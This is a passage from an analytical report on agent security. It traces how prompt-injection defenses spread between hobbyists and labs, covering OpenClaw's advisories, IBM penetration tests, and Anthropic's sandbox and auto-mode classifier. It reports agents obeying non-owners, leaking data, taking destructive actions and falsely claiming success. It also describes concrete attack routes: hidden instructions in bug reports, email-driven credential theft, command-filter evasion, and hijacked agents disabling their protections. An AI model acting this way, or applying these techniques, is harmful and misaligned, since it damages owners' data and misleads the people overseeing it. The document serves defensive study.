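OpenAI's security guidance takes a similar approach but credits different sources. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 the company said prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The following March, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommended designing agents on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who will sometimes believe a dishonest customer, so a sensible employer limits how much the worker can refund.

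According to the guidance, an attack needs a "source", a way to influence the agent, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. For the email assistant, the stranger's message is the source and sending mail is the sink. One safeguard, Safe Url, looks for cases where the agent would send information from a conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. OpenAI says elsewhere that its link protection aims only to stop an agent from quietly leaking data through a web address. It does not make the page itself trustworthy.

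OpenAI's guidance credits outsiders for reporting attacks. It cites a 2023 article by the independent security researcher Johann Rehberger and reproduces a hostile email that unnamed outside researchers reported in 2025. The email resembled an ordinary message about a company reorganization and worked half the time in testing. The guidance does not mention Willison, the dual-model pattern or the trifecta. Willison had warned about leaks through web addresses in April 2023, but "source" and "sink" are established terms in software security, so OpenAI's engineers could easily have reached the same design without him.

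In June 2026, OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts ChatGPT's outgoing network requests. It is meant to prevent the final step of a data theft, but it leaves hostile instructions in place. Willison described this as cutting off one leg of the trifecta, which was his interpretation and not a credit from OpenAI. Two months later, an Anthropic employee joked that the company should have titled its article about an automatic check on agents' actions "defeating the lethal trifecta". The joke shows that someone at a third lab knew the phrase, but it doesn't show where the check came from.

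| Outside idea | Later lab document | Time between them | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-model pattern, April 25, 2023 | Google DeepMind's CaMeL, by April 11, 2025 | Just under 2 years | Credited |
| Lethal trifecta, June 16, 2025 | Meta's Agents Rule of Two, October 31, 2025 | 137 days | Credited |
| Chromium's Rule of 2, 2019 | Meta's Agents Rule of Two, October 31, 2025 | About 6 years | Credited, to a company's project |
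| Warning about leaks through web addresses, April 25, 2023 | OpenAI's guidance, March 11, 2026 | Nearly 3 years | Similar only |

The difference between the first two intervals probably reflects the work involved more than how attentive each lab was. DeepMind's team had to find a flaw, build an interpreter and test it, whereas Meta wrote a guideline. Meta says it developed the rule to protect its own systems as well as to help other developers, but its article gives only hypothetical agents as examples, which doesn't show that Meta follows the rule itself.

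### How much came from hobbyists

Willison freely published a memorable name for prompt injection, a design that researchers could improve and a short test that developers can apply without special training. He did this as a commentator and independent developer, and DeepMind's paper says he proposed the dual-model pattern "theoretically". He had written a few dozen lines of code to let a model use tools, but he did not build the dual-model assistant or run it for users. The hobbyist agent projects of 2023 contributed little beyond giving people such as Greshake and colleagues an example of where the technology was heading.

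Academics did much of the remaining work. Greshake and colleagues established the danger of indirect injection, and Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* credits CaMeL to Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich and collaborators. CaMeL's tags and data tracking come from older security engineering. The credits show that the labs knew and used Willison's work, but not that they would have failed to develop similar defenses without it.

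The labs also tested defenses themselves. In October 2025, a team of 14, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defenses. Most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. When attackers could adapt to each defense and keep trying, they got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time. Participants in a 500-person competition defeated all 12. Willison had argued since September 2022 that using more AI to detect injection would not be reliable enough, but the labs and their academic partners supplied the measurements.

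Training has since made models harder to hijack. In June 2026 Willison reported that 6,000 attempts by email had failed to extract a secret from one OpenClaw assistant. He still advised against relying on a model where an attack could cause irreversible damage, since a more skilled attacker might succeed.

The design rules are hardest to apply to the agents that hobbyists most want. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, including researchers from Google, IBM and several universities, recommend designing agents so that any untrusted text they read cannot trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current language models, and suggest building agents for narrower tasks instead. A company can sell an assistant that only makes bookings, but someone who installs a personal agent usually wants it to read everything, remember it and act on it.

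## OpenClaw: failures and fixes recorded in public

The 2025 design rules fit agents like OpenClaw worst. OpenClaw runs continuously on its owner's computer, takes requests through messaging apps, and can read files, browse the web, send email and run commands. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, began it as an experiment and published it in November 2025 under the name Warelay. It became widely known in January 2026 as Clawdbot. After trademark complaints from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on January 27 and OpenClaw three days later.

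By March 2, OpenClaw had 247,000 GitHub stars, more than AutoGPT had gained in three years. OpenClaw's license lets anyone copy the code, even into a competing commercial product, a use that AutoGPT's current license forbids. A frontier lab can therefore study OpenClaw's flaws and reuse the fixes directly.

### From a message to an action

Suppose the owner sends a Telegram message asking the agent to move a dentist appointment:

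1. A channel adapter, the code that connects OpenClaw to one messaging service, checks whether the sender is on the owner's allowlist.
2. The adapter passes the message to the gateway, a central program that authenticates the other components and routes messages between them.
3. The agent runtime assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model will receive. This includes the request, the earlier conversation, stored memories and the instructions in any installed skills.
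4. The model, which may come from Anthropic, OpenAI or another provider, replies with a tool call.
5. The runtime handles simple calls itself, such as reading a file. It sends commands through the gateway to the local execution component, which compares them with a list of approved commands.
6. If the sandbox is on, the command runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. Otherwise it runs directly on the owner's computer.

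Memory and skills make the agent more useful, but they also give attackers new opportunities. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of OpenClaw Agents* that hostile text in an agent's memory can influence later tasks long after its source has disappeared. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with code, that anyone can publish. Once the owner installs a skill, the agent treats the instructions in it as if they came from the owner.

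### 470 advisories in 75 days

A security advisory is a formal report of a flaw, which a project's maintainers may publish or reject. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified 470 advisories filed between January 31 and April 15, 2026. The first 73 arrived by February 16, at about 4 a day. Another 150 followed in the last 12 days of February, at about 12 or 13 a day, while the maintainers were still merging the first repairs. The remaining 247 arrived in March and early April, at about 5 a day.

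| Component | Advisories by a February count | Advisories by April 15 | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Message channels | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command approval | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Other tool handling (files, browser and so on) | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Skills and plug-ins | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Model's context | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
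| Host operating system | 0 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Connection to the model provider | 0 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Communication between agents | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% |

The gateway had the most advisories and the most serious ones, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. This is unsurprising, because every other component relies on the gateway for trust decisions.

### Repeated mistakes

Many of the advisories describe the same few mistakes in different parts of the code. One mistake was in how OpenClaw identified senders. Messaging services usually give each account a permanent identifier and a name its owner can change. Several of OpenClaw's channel adapters accepted a match on either one, so if the allowlist contained "alice", a stranger could get through by adopting that name. Suwansathit and colleagues found 13 advisories with this cause in the February data, involving services including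 Telegram, Discord and Google Chat.

OpenClaw's automated tests for Telegram had checked that the allowlist accepted usernames, so the flaw was more than an oversight. When the maintainers fixed it, they reversed the test so that it required usernames to be rejected. They also wrote a tool to replace the usernames in owners' existing settings with permanent identifiers, because the fix would otherwise have locked out legitimate contacts. The mistake kept recurring because each adapter had its own identity check. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared check would have prevented all 13 advisories.

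Command approval failed for another reason. OpenClaw judged a command by its text, but the effect of a command depends on how the computer interprets that text. Between February 22 and 24, the maintainers repaired three flaws of this type:

- OpenClaw's check and the shell interpreted a line break differently, so the check could miss a second command inside the first.
- An owner who approved one program could unknowingly approve many others, because that program was a bundle of small tools.
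- OpenClaw blocked a dangerous option under its full name, but the program also accepted abbreviations of the name.

A longer list of forbidden text would not solve the general problem. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest either interpreting each command as the shell would or avoiding the shell by starting an approved program directly and passing its inputs separately.

This lesson had been public since June 2023, when Positive Security reported that shell commands take too many forms for AutoGPT's simple filter. OpenClaw, the next popular hobbyist project, appeared almost two and a half years later with a more elaborate filter of the same kind, and that filter accounts for most of the 77 advisories on command approval. OpenClaw's developers either did not see the warning or decided to accept the risk. Either way, publishing the lesson was not enough to get it adopted, even by other hobbyists.

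OpenClaw's sandbox also had a weakness similar to one in AutoGPT's. In 2023, code inside one AutoGPT container could change the file that set the container's limits. OpenClaw passed its container settings to Docker, the software that runs the containers, without checking them. Anyone who could change those settings, including a hijacked agent with access to the configuration, could give the container access to the rest of the computer. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed 6. The original design had evidently relied on Docker's defaults for nearly all its protection.

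The most serious problems came from trust checks scattered across components. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three flaws, each rated moderate or high, that together gave an attacker control of the owner's computer. First, a tool call could make the gateway software connect to an address the attacker chose. Second, that connection carried the gateway's access token, which works like a password. Third, anyone with the token could change the list of approved commands. Each component relied on a check that no other component made. The maintainers fixed all three flaws, but the researchers expect similar combinations until a single check covers the whole path from the original request to the final action.

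Owners had only a few days to install the fix for a related flaw before its details became public. The gateway's control page accepted an address from a web link and sent the owner's token to that address. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, researchers at the security company DepthFirst found the flaw, the maintainers released a fix in late January, and the details became public on February 3.

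### How much was specific to agents

Most of these mistakes could occur in any program that handles logins and commands. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that many vulnerabilities in agents are types long known in older software.

The table by component gives a rough way to measure this. Four of its rows concern parts that ordinary software lacks: skills, the model's context, the connection to the model provider, and communication between agents. Together they account for

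28 + 11 + 2 + 1 = 42 of 470 advisories,

or about 9 percent. In the February count, the figure was 12 of 190, or about 6 percent.

These percentages are rough because the researchers sorted the advisories by where each flaw was, not by what caused it. Some of the 42 are conventional, such as a critical flaw that let a plug-in write files outside its permitted folder during installation, a type of error much older than language models. Some of the other 428 matter mainly because a model is involved. One of the channel flaws passed unfiltered Slack content to the agent, which opened a route for prompt injection, and the command-approval list exists only because a model writes the commands.

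Advisories also leave out much of what is new, because they normally describe defects that programmers can fix by changing the code. When a model follows instructions in a hostile email, OpenClaw's code may be working as its developers intended, so there may be no defect for an advisory to describe. A malicious finance skill, for example, got around command approval because it included instructions for users to install a harmful program themselves. It appears in the public record as an ordinary bug report, not an advisory.

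The one advisory on communication between agents does describe something new. When one agent session sent a message to another, OpenClaw stored it as though the user had typed it, partly because model providers expect a conversation to alternate between user and assistant. An attacker who had hijacked one session could therefore give orders to others with the user's apparent authority. OpenClaw now records where each message came from and uses ordinary code to keep messages from other sessions out of the agent's memory. In the current conversation, however, it only shows the model a short label, which the model may ignore. CaMeL enforces such distinctions in code.

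### What the maintainers rejected

The 470 advisories are only part of what people sent in. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on the OpenClaw website, Steinberger counted all the advisories the project received between January 10 and April 30, 2026.

| Rating | Received | Published | Rejected as invalid | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 109 | 14 | 95 | 87% |
| All others | 1,200 | 521 | 651 | 54% |
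| Total | 1,309 | 535 | 746 | 57% |

The remaining 28, none of them critical, were in neither group. The 470 that Suwansathit and colleagues studied probably all come from the published group, since their mid-April total is close to the project's own total for the end of the month.

Steinberger attributes the high rejection rate among critical reports to the prestige researchers gain from finding a serious flaw in a famous project. Many of the rejected reports described things OpenClaw is supposed to do, such as running commands or loading plug-ins. Others described misuse by someone who already had the access token. Up to 15 advisories arrived each day, too many for the maintainers to treat each one as an emergency.

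The maintainers therefore wrote a trust model, which states whom OpenClaw trusts and which behavior is intentional. Its central assumption is that each agent serves one trusted person. The maintainers can use it to check whether a report shows somebody crossing a boundary. They can close a report that the owner can make the agent run a command, but if a stranger who isn't on the allowlist can do the same, the flaw is real. OpenClaw had its trust model within months, whereas OpenSSL had no such policy until after Heartbleed.

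A written rule makes decisions faster and more consistent, but the people who apply this one also wrote it, and no one outside the project has checked their 746 rejections. A rejection means that OpenClaw is behaving as its developers intended, but that behavior can still be unsafe. When the maintainers close a report about a dangerous optional mode, the owner still bears the risk.

Steinberger also writes that new reports fell significantly over those months because the software had become harder to attack. The repairs probably contributed, but researchers may also have lost interest once the easiest flaws were gone. Ozment and Schechter faced the same uncertainty with OpenBSD.

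Some of the fixes had drawbacks for ordinary owners. Steinberger says the maintainers tightened allowlists and accepted that some features would stop working for people with a single computer, even though most of the changes protect against threats in shared installations. Automatic screening also flagged harmless skills. In one month, the team closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub, the public site for sharing skills, and about 460 of them were appeals from authors whose skills the filter had wrongly marked as suspicious.

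### Automated flaw-finders

Many of the advisories came from specialists who had studied the code, some of them using AI. This fits poorly with user-innovation theory, which predicts that the people who run a new kind of agent will be the first to find its problems.

AISLE, a security company, used an automated system to search OpenClaw for vulnerabilities for about two weeks. In mid-February its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, reported in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that the system had found the vulnerabilities behind 15 of the first 73 published advisories, or 21 percent. Maintainers rated one of the 15 critical, nine high and five moderate. The next most successful finder had nine. Suwansathit and colleagues call this first wave of advisories a coordinated audit, but Fort's list of credits includes many separate contributors.

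Most of AISLE's findings were flaws in how OpenClaw decided who could reach the agent. In the critical one, the voice-call add-on checked only the last digits of a caller's number against its allowlist and accepted callers whose number was blank. An anonymous caller could therefore reach the agent and its tools.

Fort's account is partly an advertisement for AISLE, but OpenClaw's public credits support the count. Fort also acknowledges that OpenClaw was an easier target than OpenSSL and curl, where the same system had found flaws despite decades of expert review. OpenClaw was a few months old, and hardly anyone had audited it.

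Automated systems can now do much of the tedious code review that OpenSSL lacked for years. They can also find some flaws without a user's experience of the software. An owner's experience of an unusual home setup is hard to pass on, in von Hippel's terms, but a faulty identity check is fully visible in the code, so AISLE's system could find it without ever using the agent to manage an inbox.

The maintainers use similar tools. Automatic scanners, including OpenAI's Codex Security, examine changes before the maintainers accept them, and ClawSweeper helps sort incoming reports. People still have to decide which findings are real. In January, curl's developers stopped paying for reports because so many described flaws that nobody could exploit.

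### What users reported and recommended

The best source on ordinary users' experience is a study from October 2026. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) searched more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums, written between January and July. Two language models selected 1,218 candidates, and human reviewers kept the 162 that described a concrete security concern. The researchers also kept 180 of 358 security issues from OpenClaw's GitHub page.

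They found 521 weaknesses in these posts and issues, and some reports contained several. The largest group, 35 percent, involved access, such as an agent doing things its owner had not permitted. Exposure of private information made up 18 percent and injection 17 percent. Unsafe skills, plug-ins and other outside code made up 12 percent.

Several Reddit posts describe failures that nobody could have found by reading the code alone. One owner connected an agent to Discord and Telegram, and it began sending messages on the owner's Discord and Instagram accounts without permission. Another agent kept repeating a failed task while its owner slept and used about two million tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, in six hours. AutoGPT users had complained about expensive loops in 2023, so better models had not eliminated the problem.

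Other posts repeated news reports or warned about attacks that the writer had not experienced, so Akhond and colleagues treat the posts as evidence of concerns, not as confirmed vulnerabilities. The models that filtered the posts may also have missed some relevant ones. Reviewers checked 500 rejected posts and found none that were relevant. But if one in 200 rejected posts were relevant, the study would be missing roughly 120 posts, and a check of 500 would still find none of them about 8 percent of the time.

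The comments under the 162 posts contained 543 suggestions for making OpenClaw safer, which the researchers sorted into seven groups.

| Type of suggestion | Share of 543 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access | 27% | Give the agent its own GitHub key, which can only propose changes |
| Isolate the agent | 17% | Run it in a container with read-only permissions |
| Monitor it | 14% | Keep a record of each action for later review |
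| Distrust outside skills | 12% | Write your own |
| Protect passwords and keys | 10% | Keep real credentials out of experiments |
| Require human approval | 10% | Confirm each change before the agent makes it |
| Restrict the network | 10% | Keep the agent's interface off the public internet |

All seven are standard computer security advice, so these users were mostly passing on known containment techniques. The study counts recommendations, and nobody knows how many people followed their own advice. Akhond and colleagues conclude from the repetition that users are making up for safeguards the framework lacks. They want such measures built in and turned on by default.

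### Isolation as a choice or a starting point

NanoClaw, an alternative to OpenClaw, is designed around isolation and runs its agents in containers, where they can access only the files the owner shares. If an agent misunderstands a request to tidy a folder, it can damage the shared folders but not family photos stored elsewhere on the computer. NanoClaw is also a smaller program than OpenClaw, which leaves fewer places for flaws. As with any sandbox, though, an agent can still misuse any accounts it can reach from inside.

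OpenClaw still makes isolation optional. Version 2.0, released on August 30, 2026, is easier to install and lets several people share a session. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of a review in The Register, reports that a new sandbox for untrusted code is off by default. The release also added a protected store for passwords and keys but does not encrypt them on disk, so anyone who copies the file can read them. The shared sessions lack separate file and network boundaries.

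Easier installation makes these defaults more important. In January, a maintainer warned that OpenClaw was far too dangerous for anyone who could not use a command line. Version 2.0 is meant for a wider public, including the beginners least likely to look for a sandbox setting. OpenAPS, by contrast, had cautious defaults that patients had to relax deliberately.

A practical argument for leaving OpenClaw's sandbox off by default is that many owners want an agent that can use all their files and programs, which a strict sandbox would prevent. But if the sandbox were on by default, those owners could turn it off themselves. With it off, beginners who never open the settings get the riskier arrangement without choosing it.

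### Agents of Chaos

The best-known experiment with OpenClaw agents dates from February 2026. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) ran six agents around the clock on isolated virtual machines (simulated computers). The agents used either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each agent had an email account, a shell, access to the chat service Discord, and a memory that lasted between conversations, and it could rewrite its own configuration files. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers gave the agents ordinary requests and also tried to manipulate them.

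The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed sensitive information and took destructive actions. Some also reported success when they had failed. One agent, asked to delete a confidential email, disabled its own mail program and reported that it had solved the problem, according to The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email nuked its ...* Disabling a mail program does not normally delete messages from the provider's server, so an owner who believed the report would have lost the use of email without protecting the confidential message. A sandbox would not have prevented this, because the agent was allowed to control its own mail program.

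Steinberger objected that the researchers presented their results as what users get "out of the box" after disabling OpenClaw's guardrails, giving the agents broad shell access with administrator powers, and leaving the sandbox off. The paper later acknowledged that the guardrails were disabled. Steinberger also argued that the agents were never meant for such a test. OpenClaw assumes one trusted person per agent, and anyone else allowed to use the agent gets the same powers. Under this design, groups should divide their agents and passwords according to whom they trust, and turn on the sandbox.

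The complaint about guardrails is fair. Shapira and colleagues did not also test agents with the guardrails on, so their experiment cannot show how often a normal installation would fail or how much the guardrails would help. The complaint about the sandbox is much weaker because the sandbox is off by default, so in that respect the test matched what a new user gets.

The assumption of one trusted person is also hard to maintain in ordinary use. Even if only its owner gives it orders, an agent with an email account receives text from strangers, which leaves it open to prompt injection. Maintainers can use OpenClaw's trust model to decide which reports to accept, but it does not protect the agent from a persuasive email.

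### The September audit

By spring 2026, OpenClaw was no longer purely a volunteer effort. Steinberger had joined OpenAI in February, and a nonprofit foundation was taking over the project. Tencent had provided full-time maintainers, Nvidia had contributed engineers' time, and Microsoft and GitHub had helped through a fund for open-source security. OpenSSL had received comparable support only after Heartbleed.

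OpenAI also sponsored a professional audit through a program for open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the security company's engineers used AI models, including GPT-5.5-Cyber, to search for flaws. In the program's first week, they proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 issues across 19 projects. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, engineers check each finding before passing it on so that maintainers aren't flooded with false reports.

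ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reported on September 21 that Trail of Bits had found 24 confirmed flaws in OpenClaw, of which 2 were rated high, 16 medium and 6 low. None was critical, whereas the project had published 14 critical advisories by the end of April. This is consistent with Steinberger's view that OpenClaw had become safer, although one audit cannot rule out remaining critical flaws. OpenAI was also an interested party because it employed the project's founder.

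The maintainers fixed the flaws before the results became public, and version 2.0 included the fixes. The same release left the sandbox off by default. An auditor looking for places where the code breaks its own rules may not count a risky default as a flaw, because the developers chose it.

Several of the causes were further examples of the scattered trust checks that Suwansathit and colleagues had described in April, so five months of repairs had not removed the underlying weakness. Some permissions did not carry over correctly when an agent's request passed through several steps. In other places, OpenClaw used more than one internal name for the same thing, or checked one resource and then acted on another.

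The auditors' findings imply that OpenClaw has to check permissions during a task as well as at the start, so that withdrawing someone's access takes effect immediately. If it checks only at the start, the agent will keep working on a colleague's request after the owner has withdrawn that colleague's access. This lesson applies particularly to agents that work for hours without supervision.

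## Proprietary agents: what closed developers found for themselves

Researchers could count OpenClaw's flaws because the project publishes its advisories. Companies that sell closed agents usually keep their code, bug reports and security tests private, so comparisons depend on the few cases that they or their testers chose to describe. The most direct evidence comes from Eykholt and colleagues, a team at IBM Research that regularly carries out penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. In May 2026, they published the results of two 2025 tests of proprietary agents.

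### IBM's tests of two closed products

One product was an assistant that suggested fixes for bugs in code stored on GitHub. When a project's owner tagged a bug report, the assistant read the report, searched a copy of the code and proposed a fix. The testers had the product's source code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a separate running copy to attack. They considered the source code a convenience, since a determined attacker could have learned much the same from the assistant's public replies.

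The assistant could run only the shell commands on an allowlist, which its developers had based on the commands it used most in benchmark tests. They left out obviously destructive commands and blocked some options for the permitted ones. But the filter only compared text with fixed patterns, and several permitted commands had little-known features that could start any other program. The testers used these features to run code of their choice on the company's servers.

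Anyone who could file a bug report could have done the same. GitHub reports can contain text that doesn't appear on the displayed page, and the assistant read the raw version, so an attacker could hide instructions from the owner who tagged the report. Owners can't meaningfully consent to instructions they can't see, which undermines the developers' argument that owners who tagged a report were "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent".

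The container around the assistant did little to limit the damage because it allowed connections to outside computers and had access to cloud storage holding copies of other projects that used the assistant. The company's monitoring did not flag the activity because it came from one of the company's own trusted services.

The other product was a platform for building chatbots, which a company offered as part of a larger AI service. The testers acted as an ordinary customer. Customers could add tools written in Python, and the developers had imposed few restrictions because they expected customers to add safeguards before deploying a chatbot. The testers could therefore run any code on the platform. In one attempt, the model described the code as potentially unsafe and ran it anyway. The container held leftover security certificates and addresses of internal services. Its storage also kept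 files from earlier sessions, which could have exposed one customer's data to another.

| Protection | The closed products in 2025 | OpenClaw in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Command filter | GitHub assistant: judged commands by their text and missed what permitted ones could do | Judged commands by their text, with similar gaps |
| Isolation | Both: containers with open network access and access to sensitive material | Container available but off by default |
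| User approval | GitHub assistant: one tag counted as consent to everything | Approving one program could unknowingly approve many others |

Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw's code as it stood in February 2026. Its maintainers had already added many protections, including allowlists for senders, tools and devices, and scans of skills for malicious code. The researchers worried that owners would misconfigure so many overlapping rules. They also noted that an agent running with its owner's full privileges can change its own settings, so a hijacked agent could turn off its protections one by one.

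The mistakes were similar, but a break-in at a shared service can expose many customers, while someone who takes over an OpenClaw agent usually gains access to one owner's computer and accounts.

These results don't show how frontier labs' own agents would have performed. The paper names neither product, and the GitHub assistant used open-source models. The two tests also don't give a failure rate, because the paper doesn't report how many other agents the team tested or what it found in them.

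### First to discover, first to publish

IBM's testers found weak command filters in 2025, probably before OpenClaw existed, and promptly told the developers concerned. The public could not read about the tests until IBM's paper came out, between 4 and 17 months later, depending on the month of the tests. OpenClaw's maintainers publicly repaired several filters with the same type of flaw in February 2026, three months before the paper, so going by publication dates alone, they appear to have learned about the flaw before IBM did.

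Positive Security had published the general lesson before either group, when it described the same weakness in AutoGPT's command filter in June 2023. The first public report of this failure mode therefore came from a hobbyist project, although a security company found it there. The GitHub assistant's developers repeated the mistake about two years later, despite the stricter reviews that proprietary software usually gets.

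The first discovery of a failure shows which people or working conditions brought it to light, but everyone else could begin to protect themselves only once it was published. IBM's private reports helped two development teams in 2025, while AutoGPT's public reports were available to anyone.

The distinction also affects how to grade absorption. If a lab discovers a flaw privately and a hobbyist publishes it a month later, the lab's fix is independent, even if the public dates make it look copied. For most closed products, nobody outside the lab can rule this out. Anthropic has published enough about its own agents to show that months can pass between discovery and publication.

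Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, described an internal exercise held that February with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which runs on the user's own computer. A researcher emailed an employee ordinary-looking instructions to paste into Claude Code. One step sent passwords to an outside address, and Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repetitions. Defenses against prompt injection look for instructions that differ from the user's wishes, but here the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access could reliably stop such an attack.

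Outsiders made some of the other discoveries. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, they filed three reports that Claude Code processed material from a project's folder before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic now delays this step until the user agrees. Another report concerned Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code inside a virtual machine. The machine could connect only to approved internet addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own service. Hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. The allowlist worked as designed, but its designers had overlooked what someone could do with data at an approved address. Anthropic now also checks that each request belongs to the user's own session.

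Anthropic found that established isolation software held up well across its products and that the failures were in the parts its engineers had written. AutoGPT's and OpenClaw's containers had failed in the same way.

### Anthropic's incident log

Anthropic also learns from its employees, who use Claude Code every day and report what goes wrong. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes an internal log of cases where an agent did something its user had not intended.

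One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to change the structure of a database that a live service was using. In a fourth case, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task on a shared cluster. The agent looked for the job with the closest matching name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to a colleague.

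None of these cases involved an attacker. According to Anthropic, the agents were overeager, meaning they pursued the user's goal by steps the user would not have approved. OpenClaw owners reported similar behavior on Reddit in 2026. Anthropic hasn't published dates for its log entries, so it's impossible to tell which group noticed the problem first. Both had people using agents for real work, so each could easily have found the problem alone.

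### From asking the user to checking automatically

Claude Code originally asked the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Within weeks, Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue, in which people who get many requests stop reading them. Usage records showed that users approved about 93 percent of requests. Engineers then added a sandbox that let the agent work freely inside the project folder, with network access blocked by default, which reduced requests by 84 percent. Anthropic published the sandbox's source code, so hobbyists can use it too.

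The sandbox gets in the way when a task needs the network or other parts of the computer, and some users responded by turning off all permission checks. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user:

1. A scanner examines material that the agent is about to read, such as a web page. If the material looks like prompt injection, the framework adds a warning for the agent.
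2. When the agent proposes an action, ordinary rules allow it immediately if it belongs to a low-risk category, such as reading a file.
3. Other actions go to a classifier, a model that sorts them into acceptable and dangerous. It receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, without the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse from the agent cannot affect the result.
4. A quick filter clears most of these actions. If it flags one, the classifier examines that action again with more careful reasoning.
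5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent has to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the framework stops and asks the user.

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to tidy up old branches, and the agent proposes deleting every old branch on the shared server. The classifier should block the deletion because the user may have meant only their own copies, and it could be permanent.

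Anthropic published error rates for the quick filter alone and for the complete check:

| Test | Quick filter alone | Complete check |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents: share of harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions: share missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: share missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look greatly reduces unnecessary blocks but also lets more dangerous actions through. Even an error rate of 0.4 percent adds up over a long session. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one unnecessary block in 200 actions is

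1 − 0.996^200 ≈ 55 percent,

which is why a block only makes the agent try again. At the quick filter's rate, the same session would have about 17 unnecessary blocks.

The 17 percent figure is the most relevant to safety and also the least certain. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it, so the sample contains no failures that everyone overlooked. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated the user's agreement to something related as permission. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended continuing to run the agent in an isolated environment.

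### Is the automatic check safer than a person?

Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove that people are careless. To test attention directly, Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that testers refused the command 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

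The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting real projects would probably do better. But they would have to do far better to match auto mode. Low stakes alone also don't easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes were the same throughout.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model did the grading.

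Outside testers helped find weaknesses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, supplied artificial attacks, and after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7 percent of them, down from 12 percent. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts at prompt injection against each of several models. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but even without auto mode only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so nearly all the protection in that test came from the models themselves.

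By August 2026, users were approving 97 percent of requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, and nearly half of active users had written rules that let at least some commands run without a request. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers that month.

Willison and OpenAI's researchers had both warned in 2023 that people would approve requests without reading them. Anthropic later measured the problem across a very large number of sessions and built a replacement for manual approval. Its approach resembles the earlier public advice, but no published credit connects the two.

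At least one user had also started building a replacement. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, made a prototype that sent each pending action to a small model. The prototype approved routine actions, about 90 percent of them, and sent the sensitive ones to a person. Zhou abandoned it when Anthropic released auto mode. Von Hippel's theory would predict this of a lead user, except that Zhou's prototype was an internal company tool. Outsiders might never have heard of it if Anthropic had not interviewed him for a promotional article.

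### What hobbyists could hardly have learned

Some safety knowledge depends on access that an OpenClaw owner doesn't have. The owner can test any model that a company sells, but can't test one still in development, change how a lab trains its next model, or see how thousands of other people respond to permission requests.

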